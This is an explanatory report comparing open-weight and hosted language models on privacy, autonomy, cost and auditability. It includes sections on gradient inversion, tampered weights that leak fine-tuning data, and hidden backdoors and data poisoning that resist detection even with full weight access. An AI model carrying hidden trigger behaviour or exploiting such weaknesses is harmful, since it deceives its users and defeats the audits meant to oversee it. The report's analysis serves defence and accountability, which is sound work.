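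Joint training adds the risk of gradient inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs private examples from shared updates. Agrawal and Mayer list two defences that let a coordinating server combine the updates without reading individual ones. Secure aggregation splits the calculation so that only the total is visible, and homomorphic encryption computes on encrypted numbers. Neither stops the finished model from repeating a record, so a group of hospitals may also need differential privacy. Full fine-tuning and adapters expose participants to the most attacks but also let them use all of these defences, while users of a hosted model have to rely on the provider for some of the protection.

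In 2024 Shanglun Feng and Florian Tramèr showed that someone who tampers with a model's weights before publishing them can later recover individual examples from other people's fine-tuning data. They also found that loose differential privacy guarantees give poor protection when the base model is untrustworthy, which is another reason to be wary of ε = 8. The danger of tampering is specific to downloaded models, and running one on the clinic's own hardware doesn't remove it.

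The attacker still needs to reach the tuned model or its answers, so a model that only the clinic's staff can use is a much harder target than a public chatbot. The clinic should also download the weights from the original developer and compare the files' checksums, short codes that change if anyone alters a file. Cooley recommends checking where weights came from, particularly when a third party has modified them or passed them on. Checksums can't help if the original developer tampered with the weights, and hidden behaviour is difficult to find.

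### Personal data already in the base model

A model's training data may contain personal data about other people, and in Europe this can become the clinic's legal problem, even though the training data doesn't affect where the clinic's letters go. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the regulators who enforce the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Under the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance that anyone could extract that data from the model or obtain it through queries, even by accident. Regulators must consider every means people are reasonably likely to use, and a developer's claim that its model is anonymous is not enough on its own.

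This test may be harder to pass for a downloadable model. A hosted model's provider can filter answers and block suspicious users, while anyone holding the weights can remove the filters and try for as long as they like. When regulators assess whether a later user has a lawful basis for running a model, the EDPB says they should consider whether it has filters and access limits that the user cannot circumvent.

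If the model is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to running the model itself, but it still applies to the letters the clinic puts in. If the model is not anonymous and its developer broke the law in training it, regulators will ask whether the clinic made an appropriate check before using it. That check should cover where the training data came from, including whether it came from a data breach, and whether a court or regulator has found an infringement. The EDPB expects a more thorough check when the clinic's use creates greater risks for the people in the training data.

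If the developer can't correct or delete just part of the data, a regulator may order it to erase the whole dataset or even the model. The developer can't delete the clinic's copy, but regulators can assess the clinic's use separately. Sending letters to a hosted model doesn't automatically avoid the issue either, because legal responsibility depends on what each company does.

Closed training data therefore matters for this kind of privacy. The clinic can check the public list of datasets for Apertus 1.5, but for Kimi K3 it can do little more than search for court rulings. It needs only a reliable account of the sources, not the data itself.

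The EDPB left most of the detail to case-by-case decisions. The French regulator, the CNIL, published more detailed guidance in July 2025 on how developers should analyse and document whether the GDPR applies to a model, including by testing whether personal data can be extracted from it. A clinic can ask for that analysis and look for the public summary of training content that the EU's AI Act requires from developers of general-purpose models. Cooley notes that open-source developers must publish this summary too, although they are exempt from some of the Act's other documentation duties.

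## Autonomy in practice: adapting, keeping and moving a model

A clinic that downloads a model to protect its patients' letters also gains autonomy. Nobody else can alter its copy, switch it off or decide how the clinic may tune it. Users who rent a model get some of this freedom, but the provider decides how much.

### What each kind of access lets a user change

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the model. It allows the deepest changes and takes the most memory.

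In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This method suits tasks where checking an answer is easier than writing a perfect example, such as writing code that has to pass a test.

Training an adapter leaves the original weights frozen and produces a fairly small file, which only works with the model it was made for.

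Soft prompts are smaller still. Before a model processes text, it turns each fragment into a vector, a list of numbers. A soft prompt is a handful of extra vectors placed in front of the user's text. Training sets their values directly, so they need not correspond to real words. Agrawal and Mayer cite evidence that soft prompts can perform about as well as full fine-tuning when the model is large.

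Text prompts are ordinary written instructions and examples. They change what the model reads and leave the model as it was.

| Method | User holds the weights | Gray-box service | Black-box service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | yes | no | no |
| Reinforcement learning | yes | on some services | no |
| Adapters | yes | if the provider offers them | no |
| Soft prompts | yes | if the provider accepts vectors | no |
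| Text prompts | yes | yes | yes |

The table follows Agrawal and Mayer except in one cell. They mark reinforcement learning as unavailable on gray-box models, but Together AI and Thinking Machines Lab now sell it.

A provider also chooses which models customers may tune, and with which method. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one customer complained that ordinary fine-tuning was available only for versions of GPT-4.1 and reinforcement learning only for o4-mini. Reinforcement learning could in principle be used on GPT-4.1 too, but the customer had no way to try it.

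Some changes to a model aren't among the options a service offers. Suppose the schoolbook publisher finds that its model breaks words in the minority language into single letters, which makes translation slow and expensive. With the weights, the publisher can add longer fragments to the model's vocabulary and train the weights that handle them. A service that only trains adapters normally doesn't allow this.

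Even someone who relies on text prompts may not control everything the model reads. Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, asked various models for today's date through OpenRouter. The question used 12 input tokens with GPT-4o and 1,247 with xAI's Grok 4.7. The number of extra tokens with Grok was the same for every message, and most of them came from a cache, so some fixed text was being inserted before the question. Customers can't see this text or tell whether xAI or OpenRouter added it.

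### Retired models

OpenAI's shutdown of 23 October 2026 covered 17 model names, six of them for fine-tuned versions, according to Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026). The list included o4-mini, every version of it that customers had tuned, and a dated version of GPT-4o from May 2024. Users who chose that dated version to keep their results reproducible can no longer rerun their work on it.

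Customers had six months' notice, but it was easy to misread because the same web page still carried entries from 2023 under which fine-tuned models kept working after their base models were retired. OpenAI's current schedule is clearer, with each fine-tuned model shutting down on the same day as its base model.

OpenAI gave the next group, its remaining GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, less notice: three months. It announced their retirement on 14 October 2026 and will shut them down on 14 January 2027. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline. It gives no reason in the schedule for the shorter period.

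OpenAI is also closing its fine-tuning service. It stopped accepting new customers on 7 May 2026. On 2 July it excluded organisations that hadn't used a tuned model in the previous 60 days, and on 6 January 2027 it will stop everyone else from starting new jobs. A company with a tuned GPT-4.1 will lose the ability to train a replacement eight days before it loses the model. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna instead, but Tessl, a software company, reports that OpenAI won't add any models to the fine-tuning service while it winds down.

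The company can take its training examples elsewhere, but not the tuned model. Tessl reports that Google and Amazon still offer managed fine-tuning of Gemini and Claude. Microsoft will run tuned copies of GPT-4o until 31 March 2027, but customers had to sign up by 31 March 2026, five weeks before OpenAI announced that it was closing its own service.

Other providers have similar schedules. oaoage's *AI モデルの廃止・停止日の一覧（OpenAI・Claude・Gemini）* (2026), a Japanese list compiled from the providers' own pages, shows that Anthropic gave two months' notice before ending Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026. From 1 December, Google instead redirects requests for Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and charges the new model's price. Customers' software keeps running, but its answers come from a model they may never have tested.

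KBY Technologies' *Microsoft Foundry Retires 29 Models by 31 January 2027* counts 29 models that will stop working on Microsoft's AI platform in under two months. Microsoft names a replacement for only nine of them.

Moving to a new model takes work even for customers who never tuned the old one. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* points out that users accumulate prompts that work well with one provider's model and badly with others. This makes leaving harder, and the provider can later charge more for the same access.

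### Withdrawn access

A provider can also cut off one customer while still serving everyone else. In June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy the coding-tool company Windsurf, Anthropic withdrew most of Windsurf's direct access to its Claude 3 models. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said the company had less than five days' notice. Windsurf had to look for capacity from other companies that resell Claude.

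In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies that are more than half owned by firms from unsupported countries, such as China, wherever those companies operate. A Chinese group's subsidiary in Singapore could therefore lose access to Claude without changing anything about its business. A developer can write a similar exclusion into the licence for a downloadable model, but can't switch off copies people already have.

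### Silent changes

Providers set dates for retirements, but they can also change a model, or the software around it, without telling anyone. In three incidents in 2025, an altered system prompt shaped the answers xAI's Grok gave to users of the social network X. In one of them, in May, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about other subjects. xAI blamed two of the incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*).

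Those changes were obvious to anyone reading the answers. To find subtler ones, Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months. (An endpoint is one model as one provider serves it.) Every hour they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and asked for a single token in reply, together with the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens. These numbers fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so the researchers averaged them over 24 requests and compared each average with the next:

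S = (1/n) · Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i in the two periods, and n is the number of tokens. They suspected a change only when S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. In laboratory tests, the same kind of comparison could detect a single step of full fine-tuning, although small adapters were harder to detect.

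Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 were in open-weight models. This is partly because about four fifths of the endpoints belonged to companies that mainly host such models. But the rate of change also differed between companies. OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed no changes in a combined 6.9 years of observation, while Fireworks' 14 showed nine in 4.1 years. A customer who rents an open-weight model may therefore get a less stable service than one who uses a dated version of a closed model.

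The method can't distinguish a new model from new chips or new software. When the researchers asked four providers what had happened, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

Monitoring of this kind costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices, but it needs log probabilities, which only 23 per cent of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach on OpenRouter returned. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only ordinary text output. It uses prompts to which the model is almost equally likely to give either of two answers, so even a tiny change to the model can alter the text it returns. The method worked on 131 endpoints from 34 providers.

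### Renting a model that anyone can download

Many people use open-weight models on someone else's machines. *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) reports that their share of traffic through Vercel, which passes requests on to hosts, rose from 7 per cent in December 2025 to 56 per cent in August 2026. These users depend on a host, but they can replace it. *Token Arena* (2026), a benchmark of hosted models, lists 19 endpoints for gpt-oss-120b and 16 for Llama 3.3 70B. When the hosting company Anyscale closed its pay-as-you-go endpoints in August 2024, its Llama customers could take the same prompts to other hosts.

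However, the new host may not be running exactly the same model. It might have quantised the weights (stored them with fewer bits to save memory) or added its own system prompt. Gao, Liang and Guestrin developed a test for such differences and applied it in summer 2024 to 31 endpoints for four Llama models (*Model Equality Testing*, 2024).

They gave each endpoint 20 to 25 prompts, such as the opening of a Wikipedia article to continue, and collected an average of ten answers to each. They did the same with the weights that Meta had published, running on their own machines. They then measured how alike two answers were by counting the positions at which both had the same character. If k is that count, the distance between the host and the reference is

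D = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2·E[k(p, q)],

where p and p′ are reference answers to a prompt, q and q′ are the host's answers to it, and E means the average. If the two models are identical, answers from different sources resemble each other as much as answers from the same source, and D is about zero.

No audit cost more than a dollar, and 11 of the 31 endpoints failed. Perplexity failed with all four models and Amazon with three, while Azure, DeepInfra and Together AI passed every test. Liang co-founded Together AI, though the paper states that the company had no access to the results before publication. Some differences were large. For example, Perplexity's version of the smallest Llama 3 was about as far from the published weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

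The test was cautious in one respect, because an endpoint failed only if it differed from both the full-precision weights and a common 16-bit version. But failing doesn't necessarily mean giving worse answers, since on a coding task the distance was only moderately related to the difference in accuracy.

Parikh's audit of OpenRouter in October 2026 had a simpler aim, to identify the model behind each endpoint. He sent each endpoint 96 requests, such as "Name a sound", four times each. Models tend to repeat certain answers, including unusual ones, so the pattern of answers can be used to identify a model. Parikh compared each endpoint's answers with those of 94 known models and picked the most likely match. Of 96 endpoints for 13 open models, 92 matched the advertised model.

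The worst mismatch was an endpoint sold as Llama 4 Maverick that was running Google's Gemma 4. Its responses identified the model as Gemma, and the token counts on OpenRouter's bills matched the way Gemma splits text. On the day of the audit, the endpoint received four out of ten requests for Maverick that didn't specify a provider. The provider insisted it was serving Meta's official release, and by 20 October the endpoint had disappeared from OpenRouter.

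The other three cases are less clear. A Kimi K2.5 endpoint was probably running the right model with its reasoning switched off. Parikh could not determine what was running on an endpoint for DeepSeek V4 Flash or on Mistral's own endpoint for one of its older models.

Parikh also compared each endpoint with other hosts of the same model. Of the 96 endpoints, 22 differed, but 18 of those still had the right fingerprint. This suggests that wholesale substitution is rare on a large marketplace and that smaller differences are common. It can't show that hosts have improved since Gao and colleagues' audit, because Parikh used other hosts as the reference instead of the published weights.

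Other tests have found differences without identifying the cause. In *Ventor-QTest* (2026), all six third-party routes to a model differed from the developer's own. *DiFR* (2025) compared four hosts' versions of Llama 3.1 8B with the published weights. Groq's version was close to them, while those from Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. A different template for formatting conversations could produce such differences without reducing quality. Hidden prompts can also distort test results. According to Parikh, in an experiment in *AgentProv* (2026), Gao and colleagues' test wrongly rejected a genuine model 67 per cent of the time after a prompt was added.

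Running the model oneself does not guarantee the right answers either. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how an engineer set up Kimi K2 with vLLM, a popular program for running models, and got broken results when the model tried to use software tools. On the service run by Moonshot AI, the model's developer, Kimi K2 had made 1,286 tool calls without a formatting error. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes a program the company later published to check whether others are running its models correctly.

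Customers who rent a model with published weights can check a host's answers against a reference copy, because anyone can run the weights. Customers of a closed model can only compare the service with its own past answers, which leaves them in a weak position when they buy from a reseller. *AgentProv* cites a survey in which 11 of 24 endpoints reselling leading models failed an identity check, and one reseller was passing off GLM-4-9B, a small Chinese model, as GPT-5.

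A renter of an open-weight model can therefore change hosts and check up on them, unlike a customer of a closed model. But the renter has to control the machine to prevent changes and keep the exact version it tested.

### How much memory a model needs

The memory that a model's weights take up is

bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8.

A model with 27 billion parameters, such as Qwen3.8-27B, needs 13.5 gigabytes (27 × 4 ÷ 8) to store its parameters at 4 bits each, and 54 gigabytes at 16 bits each.

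| Model | Bits per parameter | Weights alone | Smallest practical hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4 | 13.5 GB | One 24 GB graphics card |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4 | 35 GB | One 48 GB card |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4 | about 60 GB | One 80 GB chip |
| Kimi K3 | about 4.5 | 1,560 GB | Twelve 141 GB chips, or eight of 288 GB |

Kimi K3's files take up 1,560 GB, more than they would at 4 bits per parameter, because some parts of the model use more bits. An Nvidia H200 chip holds 141 GB, so the weights alone need 12 chips. Most machines hold eight chips, so in practice the user needs two machines.

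Chips with more memory make this easier. AMD ran K3 on one machine with eight of its MI355X chips, which have 288 gigabytes each. Eight 192-gigabyte chips have a nominal total of 1,536 gigabytes, slightly less than the size of the model's files. Yotta Labs (2026), which rents out computing power, calls such a machine unrealistic for K3, while ghostplant's *This might be the cheapest GPU type for Kimi K3* gives instructions for running it on eight older AMD chips with 192 gigabytes each. Nominal capacities are rounded, so a fit this tight has to be tested.

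Fitting the weights is only the start, because the model also needs working memory for the text it is processing. For every token, it stores two vectors in each layer. In Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers, that comes to

2 × 80 layers × 1,024 numbers × 2 bytes ≈ 328,000 bytes per token.

One conversation of 32,000 tokens therefore takes about 10.5 gigabytes of memory, and ten at once take 105 gigabytes, three times as much as the 4-bit weights. This is one reason a machine with barely enough memory to load a model may serve only one or two people at a time. GMI Cloud, another seller of computing power, reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips to run K3 as a production service.

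A patient user can run K3 from ordinary computer memory, which is cheaper but slower. All the weights must be loaded, but the model uses only about 104 billion parameters for each token, or 52 gigabytes at 4 bits. Server memory that delivers 576 gigabytes a second could therefore support about 11 tokens a second. Featherless, a hosting company, gives that figure as a theoretical ceiling and expects much less in practice. The practical speed could be enough to summarise a batch of documents overnight, but not to hold a conversation.

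Tuning a model takes more memory than running it. A common rule of thumb for full fine-tuning is 16 bytes per parameter, for the weights, their gradients and the training algorithm's running values. By that rule, a 27-billion-parameter model needs 432 gigabytes, or four H200s, and K3 needs almost 45 terabytes, or 318 H200s. Hardly any clinic could retrain every weight in K3, although the licence allows it. Tuning with adapters takes far less memory. In the single-chip experiments that Agrawal and Mayer cite, it needed only 21 gigabytes for a compressed model with 33 billion parameters.

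### What it costs

Thunder Compute, which rents out chips, lists the hosted price of K3 as 3 dollars per million input tokens and 15 dollars per million output tokens. If a patient's letter and the instructions come to 2,000 tokens and the summary to 300, each letter costs about one cent:

2,000 × $3/1,000,000 + 300 × $15/1,000,000 = $0.0105.

The company rents out A100 and H100 chips from 1.09 dollars an hour. K3's files need at least twenty of these chips if each has 80 gigabytes of memory. If the price is per chip, running twenty around the clock costs about 15,900 dollars a month. At that price, renting is cheaper than paying per letter only if the clinic summarises more than 1.5 million letters a month. The actual break-even volume is probably higher, because this estimate uses the lowest advertised price and leaves out working memory, spare machines and staff.

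Companies that sell computing power reach the same conclusion. Yotta Labs writes that running K3 on a cluster pays off only at sustained high volume, and Thunder Compute calls the hosted service "the practical path". Both would earn more if customers rented whole clusters, which makes their advice more credible.

A small model costs much less to host. One chip at 1.09 dollars an hour, rented only during working hours, costs about 190 dollars a month and could run a 27-billion-parameter model. A clinic with 2,000 letters a month would pay about 21 dollars a month for hosted K3, so its own set-up would cost about 170 dollars more. Many clinics would accept that in return for a model that nobody else can change or retire. However, someone also has to look after the server, and their time may well cost more than the chip.

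### Who runs short of computing power

Computing power is a small obstacle for an organisation with a modest task. Dheeraj Pandey, chief executive of the software company DevRev, told Gillin that many customer and employee service tasks need only a smaller model. DevRev sells such systems, so a buyer should test the claim on its own work. If a 27-billion-parameter model under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence does the job well enough, the organisation can have almost complete autonomy for the price of a good graphics card.

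Computing power is the main obstacle for organisations that need the strongest downloadable models. The schoolbook publisher is allowed to use K3 under its licence and can download every file, but it can't run the model at a useful speed without at least eight expensive high-memory chips. In practice, it will have to choose between a smaller model that it controls and a larger one that it rents.

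A large cloud company, by contrast, already owns the chips, so it is limited by the licence, particularly any clause about selling access to the model. Customers of a closed model have no weights to run, so neither money nor hardware helps them much. OpenAI may offer some of its customers dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date, but only if they negotiate it with the sales team.

Keeping a copy of the weights is a cheap safeguard for the publisher, even if it can't run them. K3's files fit on one large hard disk and take about three and a half hours to download over a one-gigabit connection. If the host then drops or changes the model, the publisher can install the original on rented servers. It should store the code that runs the model, its training examples and any adapters in the same place, and check that its host allows it to download the adapters.

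Anyone who runs a model on rented servers depends on the servers' owner. TechNode reported in November 2026 that Oracle had cancelled a 7-billion-dollar lease of AI chips to the Chinese company Tencent under pressure from the United States. Tencent has money and develops its own models, so it already had weights and permission to use them.

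## Accountability: what can be checked without the training data

A company can run its own copy of a model for years without anyone's permission and still not know what data it was trained on. This becomes a problem when someone has to explain a decision. Suppose an employer ranks job applications with an open-weight model, and a rejected applicant's lawyer hires an auditor to find out whether the model is biased against women. The auditor can measure any bias with the weights, and often without them, but tracing its source is much harder because that usually requires the training data.

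### Which question needs which part

Each row of this table adds one part to the access in the rows above it.

| The auditor has | Questions within reach | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Does the same CV score lower under a woman's name? Can the model recite a given novel? | Why it does so, and whether it also read works it can't recite |
| Weights | Does this exact version do it every time, and by how much? Which parts of the network are involved? | Where the model learned it |
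| Training code | Which filters and rewards did the developer write? | Whether that code produced these weights |
| Training data | Was the test in the training set? Were certain works used? Which texts could have taught the bias? | Which texts actually caused it, and whether anyone planted something |

A model's outputs can prove that a text was in its training data, but rarely that it was absent. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on transparency and security, cites experiments in which researchers extracted training text from closed models just by asking questions. If a model reproduces three pages of a novel, those pages were almost certainly in its training data. Failure to reproduce any of the novel is little evidence that it was absent, because models are trained on far more text than they can reproduce.

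Access to the weights barely helps the novelist. Membership inference is generally weak against foundation models, and Zingg and colleagues report that having the weights makes it only marginally stronger. The weights help the job applicant much more.

### What the weights are enough for

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* examines when an experiment on a model supports a conclusion that will still hold later. Auditors face the same problem. The paper argues that closed models undermine such conclusions in three ways.

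The first is versioning, because providers change and retire their models. In one study, the performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at recognising prime numbers differed by up to 60 per cent between their March and June 2023 versions. OpenAI has since retired both GPT-3.5 versions, so nobody outside the company can repeat that half of the study.

The paper calls the second problem credit assignment. If a service that may include a calculator gets a sum right, a researcher can't tell whether the model did the arithmetic. Similarly, an auditor who finds that a hosted service marks women down can't tell whether the fault is in the model or in an instruction the provider added.

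The third is restricted information, since a closed service usually returns text without token probabilities. The paper gives the example of Marissa, who forgets her pillow on a camping trip and fills an old sweater with something instead. A model that understands the situation should give "leaves" a higher probability than "water", even if its first choice is some other word. Text output shows only the first choice. Asking the model to state its probabilities doesn't help, because it has no direct access to them. An auditor would also want these probabilities, since they show whether the model was close to recommending an interview.

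The paper then sorts research by the access to models, training data and code it needs. A closed model is enough to show that something is possible, or to produce an answer that people can check for themselves, such as a mathematical proof. It also suits studies of how the public uses a particular product. Open weights are sufficient for measuring how a model behaves, comparing it with others or explaining its behaviour from the outside. Closed models would be sufficient for these purposes only "in principle", if providers solved the problems above. To study the mechanism inside the network, researchers need at least the weights, and sometimes the training data or code.

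Most of this is convincing, but it needs two corrections. First, the audits by Chauvin, Gao and their colleagues show that cheap hosting services for open-weight models don't solve the versioning problem, although the paper suggests they do, so the auditor should run the weights on a machine that she controls. Second, the "yes" for measuring behaviour covers only what the model does on a given test. If the test was in the training data, a high score may come from memory instead of skill. The paper acknowledges this later, and recommends models with open data where possible.

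With the weights, the auditor can rerun the applicant's CV on the exact version the employer used, change only the name, and measure how much the probability of "reject" changes. She can also look for the parts of the network that respond to gender. These tests may be all the lawyer needs to show that the ranking was unfair, but they won't show whether the bias came from old recruitment websites, the people who rated the model's answers, or somewhere else.

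### Searching the training text

When the training data is public, the auditor can answer two of her questions by searching it for test items or for passages from a novel. The search is difficult because the data is so large.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that finds phrases in the answers of Ai2's OLMo models that also appear word for word in their training data. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, that data contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, including the examples used in post-training.

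The tool uses an index that the team built in advance. In effect, the index has an entry for every position in the training data, containing the text from that position onwards, and the entries are sorted alphabetically. Any phrase in the data therefore begins at least one entry, and a computer can look it up like a word in a dictionary. If the whole phrase isn't there, one of the two entries on either side of where it would be shares the longest opening with it, so one look-up finds the longest match from each starting point in the answer. For an answer of L tokens and a dataset of N tokens, the work grows in proportion to L × log N, which is tiny compared with reading the whole dataset.

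Most matches are common, uninteresting phrases. To find the interesting ones, the tool multiplies the frequencies of all the tokens in each match and keeps the matches with the lowest products, which tend to be long or contain rare words. It keeps one match for every 20 tokens, or about 23 for an average answer of 458 tokens. It then fetches up to ten documents for each match and ranks them by how well their words fit the conversation. Finding the matches and fetching the documents takes about 4.5 seconds.

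In one example, an OLMo model solved a math competition problem, and the tool found one step of the calculation, 10!/(4!(10−4)!) = 210, word for word in the post-training data. The step is a textbook formula with common numbers, so finding it doesn't show that the competition problem was in the data. To check that, the auditor would have to search for the problem itself.

Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as a cause of the answer or as evidence for it. Many of the matching documents are also only loosely related. On a scale from 0 to 3, GPT-4o rated the relevance of the top document at 1.82 on average, and that of the top five at 1.50. In an earlier round, its ratings broadly agreed with a human expert's.

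Exact matching also fails when someone has changed the wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. It did well on snippets of 7 tokens, which seldom contain a renamed variable. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored 29.7 to 45.3 points lower than a rival method on a measure of how high the true source ranked. Each new name breaks a long match into short pieces that many documents share. A search could miss a translated or reworded test question in much the same way, so an empty result is weaker evidence than a match.

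### Tracing a bias

A prejudice against women is harder to trace than a quotation because it probably comes from thousands of documents, none of which matters much by itself. The auditor could find a plausible source by counting how often the data associates women's names with junior jobs and comparing the pattern with the model's rankings. To establish a cause, she would ideally change the data, retrain the model and see whether the bias disappears, but hardly anyone can afford to do that with a large model. Influence functions, which use gradients to estimate each training example's effect, avoid the retraining, but Liu and colleagues consider them intractable for trillions of tokens.

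Comparing checkpoints is an easier way to narrow down where a bias came from. Xu and colleagues published separate Apertus 1.5 checkpoints for the stages of post-training, so an auditor could run the same CVs through each and see when the bias appears. If it is absent after one stage and present after the next, she only has to search the data from the later stage.

Even when developers publish their training data, some of what shaped the model may lie outside the release. Developers often train on text that another model wrote, and Zingg and colleagues cite research showing that a model can inherit traits from the one that generated its data. The Apertus team used model-written answers in the alignment stage, and another model did part of the scoring. The team can publish those answers, but not the training data of every model that wrote them.

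### Behaviour hidden in the weights

Suppose someone had trained the ranking model to favour any CV containing a certain odd phrase. This would be a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Ordinary tests would miss it unless they happened to include the phrase.

Having a model's weights is not enough to reliably find behaviour that someone has planted in it. A programmer can find a suspicious line in open source software because people write software for others to read, but a training algorithm sets a model's billions of weights, and nobody can reliably read its future behaviour from them. Zingg and colleagues cite a theoretical proof that someone can plant backdoors that remain undetectable even with full access to the weights, and a 2026 paper on encrypting a capability inside a model so that only the trigger unlocks it. Detection tools do find some planted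 behaviour, with or without the weights, but they often fail when the behaviour has no trigger. A skilled saboteur could hide behaviour in a model, but these results don't show that hidden behaviour is common in the models people download.

Access to the training data is of limited help to an auditor. A few poisoned documents among billions can be enough to compromise a model, and research from 2026 found that the harmful text need not appear verbatim in the data. Even an auditor who found a poisoned document couldn't prove that the developer planted it, because the developer might have collected it from a website that someone else had tampered with.

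A more basic problem is that outsiders can't confirm that the published data produced the published weights. With software, anyone can rebuild the program from its source and compare the two files bit by bit. Training a large model twice on the same data gives different weights, so this comparison fails even when the developer is honest. A dishonest developer could publish a clean dataset alongside weights trained on something else.

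Researchers have begun to close this gap for small models. OPEN-1B, a training run described in September 2026, lets outsiders audit how a model with about 1 billion parameters was trained, though the audit takes a lot of computing power. Another approach, attested training, uses the same kind of protected hardware as confidential computing. The chip signs a report of the training code it loaded, and the code records fingerprints of the data it read and the weights it wrote. Anyone with the published files can check them against the report, if they trust the chip's manufacturer. Attested training has so far worked only for fine-tuning and for training small models.

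This weakens the case that training code is necessary for accountability. Someone who has the code still has to trust the developer that this code trained the model. The code is still useful, because outsiders can check whether it lacks a privacy filter or feeds in the data in a manipulative order. Publishing everything also makes cheating harder, since a dishonest developer has to hide the tampering in files that anyone can inspect and use to partly retrain the model. Zingg and colleagues are right that this provides much less assurance than open source software, but it provides more than a closed model.

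### What open-weight developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they make public. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), scored 13 companies on their main models as of May 2025. The average was about 41 out of 100. IBM got 95, the highest score in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each got 14. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, xAI and Midjourney disclose nothing about their training data.

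Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored the five companies with open weights higher on average than the eight without, but scores within the open group varied widely. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose models are far more widely used, averaged 30. Amazon, whose model is closed, scored 39, ahead of DeepSeek's 32 and Alibaba's 26. According to the index, openness correlates with transparency but "isn't sufficient" for it.

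The scores on training data matter most to an auditor:

| Open-weight developer | Model | How it acquired the data | Properties of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | 100% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | 92% | 0% |
| Meta | Llama 4 | 33% | 20% |
| DeepSeek | R1 | 17% | 20% |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | 17% | 20% |

The last column covers five indicators: the data's size, its languages, its subject areas, whether any third party has direct access to it, and whether the description would let someone else replicate it. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba each scored only one point, for stating the size. An auditor can't do anything with a figure such as 15 trillion training tokens. The 13 companies averaged 15 per cent in this column, and eight scored zero.

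No company, including IBM, disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. The Index lists IBM as having released code that lets others train and run its model, but RedMonk's May 2026 survey listed IBM's training code as unpublished. Anyone who needs the code will need to check the repository for the particular Granite model.

The average score was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, then fell in 2025. Part of the fall comes from a stricter test, in which Wan and colleagues kept only 9 indicators unchanged. They also added four companies, most of which scored poorly, and had to compile the information themselves for six companies that didn't submit a report. Some of the decline, though, reflects an actual drop in disclosure. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

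The Index leaves out non-profit and academic developers, so Ai2 and the Apertus team don't appear in it. It also records whether a company has disclosed something, not whether the disclosure is true, and the models it scored now have successors. A newer check had a similar result. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none came with the data recipe that the Open Source AI Definition requires. Mozilla also praises the Swiss consortium for releasing everything, which shows that developers can do so even though the prominent releases did not.

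### The case against publishing everything

Zingg and colleagues argue that full transparency can do harm, although they work at ETH Zurich, one of the universities behind Apertus. They describe several ways open data or code might help an attacker.

- Models refuse harmful requests less reliably in languages they have seen little of. Open data shows an attacker which languages those are.
- An attacker who knows how a developer filters its data can design poisoned documents that pass the filter.
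- Some developers publish a list of web addresses in place of the data. Whoever controls one of those pages can change it later, so the next person to train on the list gets different text.

Zingg and colleagues' paper is a review with no new measurements, and the evidence behind these points is uneven. Studies they cite found that attacks succeed more often in less common languages. They cite no measurement of how much public training data helps an attacker, who could also find a weak language by trying twenty. The evidence on filters concerns the training code, not the data. The best-supported danger comes from open weights, which let people strip out a model's safety training. Zingg and colleagues call for research to quantify the added risk from each open component.

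Defenders can use the same information. A developer or outside researcher who sees that a language is scarce in the safety examples can add more, and studies suggest that this reduces the problem. Zingg and colleagues reply that models are hard to repair, because light retraining often hides a weakness without removing it and nobody can force people to replace a copy they have already downloaded. This is a serious argument against releasing the weights of a dangerous model, but a much weaker one against releasing the data. Once a developer has published the weights, keeping the data secret hinders attackers only modestly and deprives auditors of their most important evidence.

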